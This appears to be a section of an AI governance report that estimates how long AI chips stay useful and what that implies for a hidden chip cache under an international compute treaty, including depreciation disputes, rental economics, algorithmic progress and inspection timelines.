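A chip that works perfectly may still not be worth running, but chips can evidently stay in use at the frontier well after their share of sales has shrunk. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) finds that recent generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for about four years. In December 2025, Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) were the main type in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known GPU clusters, though the H100 was already three years old. A month later, the H100 brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

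IFP expects future chips to spend less than four years at the frontier, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three. But developers are slow to adopt some of the features that make new chips better. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use. Until then, an older chip without the format is at less of a disadvantage than its specifications suggest.

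Chips also remain commercially useful after they leave the frontier, though investors have argued about how long. A company that buys a chip for $30,000 and expects to use it for six years records a cost of $5,000 a year. If the chip lasts only three years, the true cost is $10,000 a year and the company has overstated its profits. Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* contrasts the five or six years that many large operators assume with two to three years of use in cutting-edge training.

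In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of using such assumptions to understate their costs by an estimated $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years because chips last that long, and that A100s were still in heavy use. The technology companies had also disagreed with each other in early 2025, when Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, and Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half.

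Rental prices so far support the longer estimates. SemiAnalysis put the rent for an H100 at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. An H100 and its share of the cooling use about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If A100s rented for the same price per unit of computing power, each would bring in about 74 cents an hour and use about 6 cents' worth of electricity. At these margins, few owners would switch off a working chip, though a glut of new chips could change that quickly.

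A secret government project might still use old chips, because it doesn't sell computing power and has no competitors to undercut. Suppose it wants 8,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. With A100s, the cluster would draw about 20 megawatts and use $14 million of electricity a year. With chips as efficient as those planned for Google's Omaha site, it would draw 3.5 megawatts and use $2.5 million. The $11.5 million difference would matter to a cloud company, but hardly to a government that feared for its security. For the project, the larger drawback of using A100s is that a 20-megawatt site is easier to find.

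According to IFP, a training cluster built from Hopper chips costs about 50 percent more than an equally powerful one built from the newer Blackwells, and IFP expects that the Chinese government would subsidize part of the difference. A project that already has the chips wouldn't face that cost. Using chips as old as the V100 would be somewhat inconvenient, because Nvidia's newest software no longer supports them, but older versions still run on them.

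### A smaller share of a larger total

Old chips' share of total computing power falls much faster than the computing power they provide. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Ampere generation, mainly the A100, made up 87 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips at the end of 2022 and 21 percent two years later. Over those two years, the computing power of the installed Ampere chips rose by about a tenth, to the equivalent of roughly 830,000 H100s.

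The next table follows the cache of 660,000 H100e from the end of 2025, when the world had about 20.2 million. The cache loses 9 percent a year. In the three scenarios, the world's stock doubles every nine months, as current sales growth implies; grows by 20 percent a year under a production cap; or shrinks by 9 percent a year because production has stopped.

| Years | Working chips in the cache (H100e) | Share if the stock doubles every nine months | Share if it grows 20% a year | Share if production stops |
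|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660,000 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 600,000 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 500,000 | 0.15% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 410,000 | 0.02% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

If current growth continues, the cache will be a negligible share of the total within about three years. The five-year figure is less reliable because it assumes a world stock of two billion H100e. At the efficiency planned for Omaha, that stock would draw about 900 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the world's present electricity output. Unless chips become much more efficient, growth will slow.

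If the regime stops production, the cache keeps its share of the world's computing power indefinitely. The share would rise if the hidden chips sat in storage while the declared ones wore out. If stored chips failed at 1 percent a year and declared ones at 9 percent, the cache would make up 4.9 percent of the total after five years. A freeze is the surest way to stop the hidden supply from growing, but it also ends the growth in declared chips that would have made the existing hidden ones unimportant. A regime that freezes production therefore has to put more effort into the opening inventory than one that lets the declared stock grow.

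The entire smuggled stock of 2025 had less computing power than the largest known AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana and which Epoch AI estimates at about 700,000 H100e.

### Better methods for old hardware

Better algorithms can offset the loss of chips to ageing, because an owner can run them on old hardware. A cache that loses 9 percent of its chips a year can still reach a given level of performance if the computing power required also falls by 9 percent a year. Published estimates of that fall are far higher. Even the slow end of the range in Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware* is a halving every 14 months, or about 45 percent a year.

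This table shows what the cache could do after three years, when about 500,000 H100e would still work. Training the model today takes 8,000 H100s for a year, so the cache could train 82 such models at the start.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | H100s needed after three years | Such models the cache could train in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 62 |
| 1.8-fold | 1,400 | 360 |
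| 2.7-fold | 410 | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | 8 | 62,000 |

Nobody would want to train thousands of copies of the same model, so the last column measures how many separate groups could each train one if the cache were split among them. Over three years, the danger from the cache shrinks by a quarter without algorithmic progress, but grows about 15-fold if algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year.

A secret project may not benefit from some of these gains, because they help large runs most or depend on features that old chips lack. But a single leak could give the owners of old chips several years of progress at once, without making their chips age any faster.

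The falling cost of running models is a separate problem. Epoch AI finds that the price of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of the drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition, so what an old chip can do wouldn't grow as fast as prices fall. Still, a chip too weak to train a dangerous model could become good enough to run one that was stolen or copied.

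### When an inspectorate could stop looking

A regime can reasonably ignore old chips if it only needs its sanctioned project to stay ahead and that project keeps growing. The largest usable hidden cluster in the middle estimate for 2025 has 92,000 H100e. In a year, it could have done more than twice as much computing as the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that continues for three more years and 9 percent of the hidden chips fail annually, a year of computing on the cluster would then amount to only about one-seventieth of a frontier run.

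That lead would also give the sanctioned project time to pause. If it stopped completely after those three years, the hidden project would need about five years to catch up by improving its algorithms 2.7-fold a year on its own, or two years at a tenfold rate. A small secret team probably couldn't match the progress of the whole field, so catching up should take longer, unless somebody leaked the sanctioned project's methods to the team.

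Old chips keep mattering if the regime forbids training runs above a fixed size. Breakage would eventually make the cache harmless, but the two failure models give very different dates. At a constant failure rate of 9 percent a year, the 660,000 H100e would take 47 years to fall to 8,000, and 96 years to fall to the 80 that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year. With Epoch AI's lifespans, the same declines would take about eight and a half and ten and a half years. Both calculations assume constant use, no repairs and no better algorithms, so they are optimistic about how soon the cache would become harmless. An inspectorate that enforces a fixed limit should plan to search for chips from before the treaty for at least a decade. Long before then, it could use failure logs from declared A100s and H100s to learn whether chip lifespans follow a bell curve or have a long tail.
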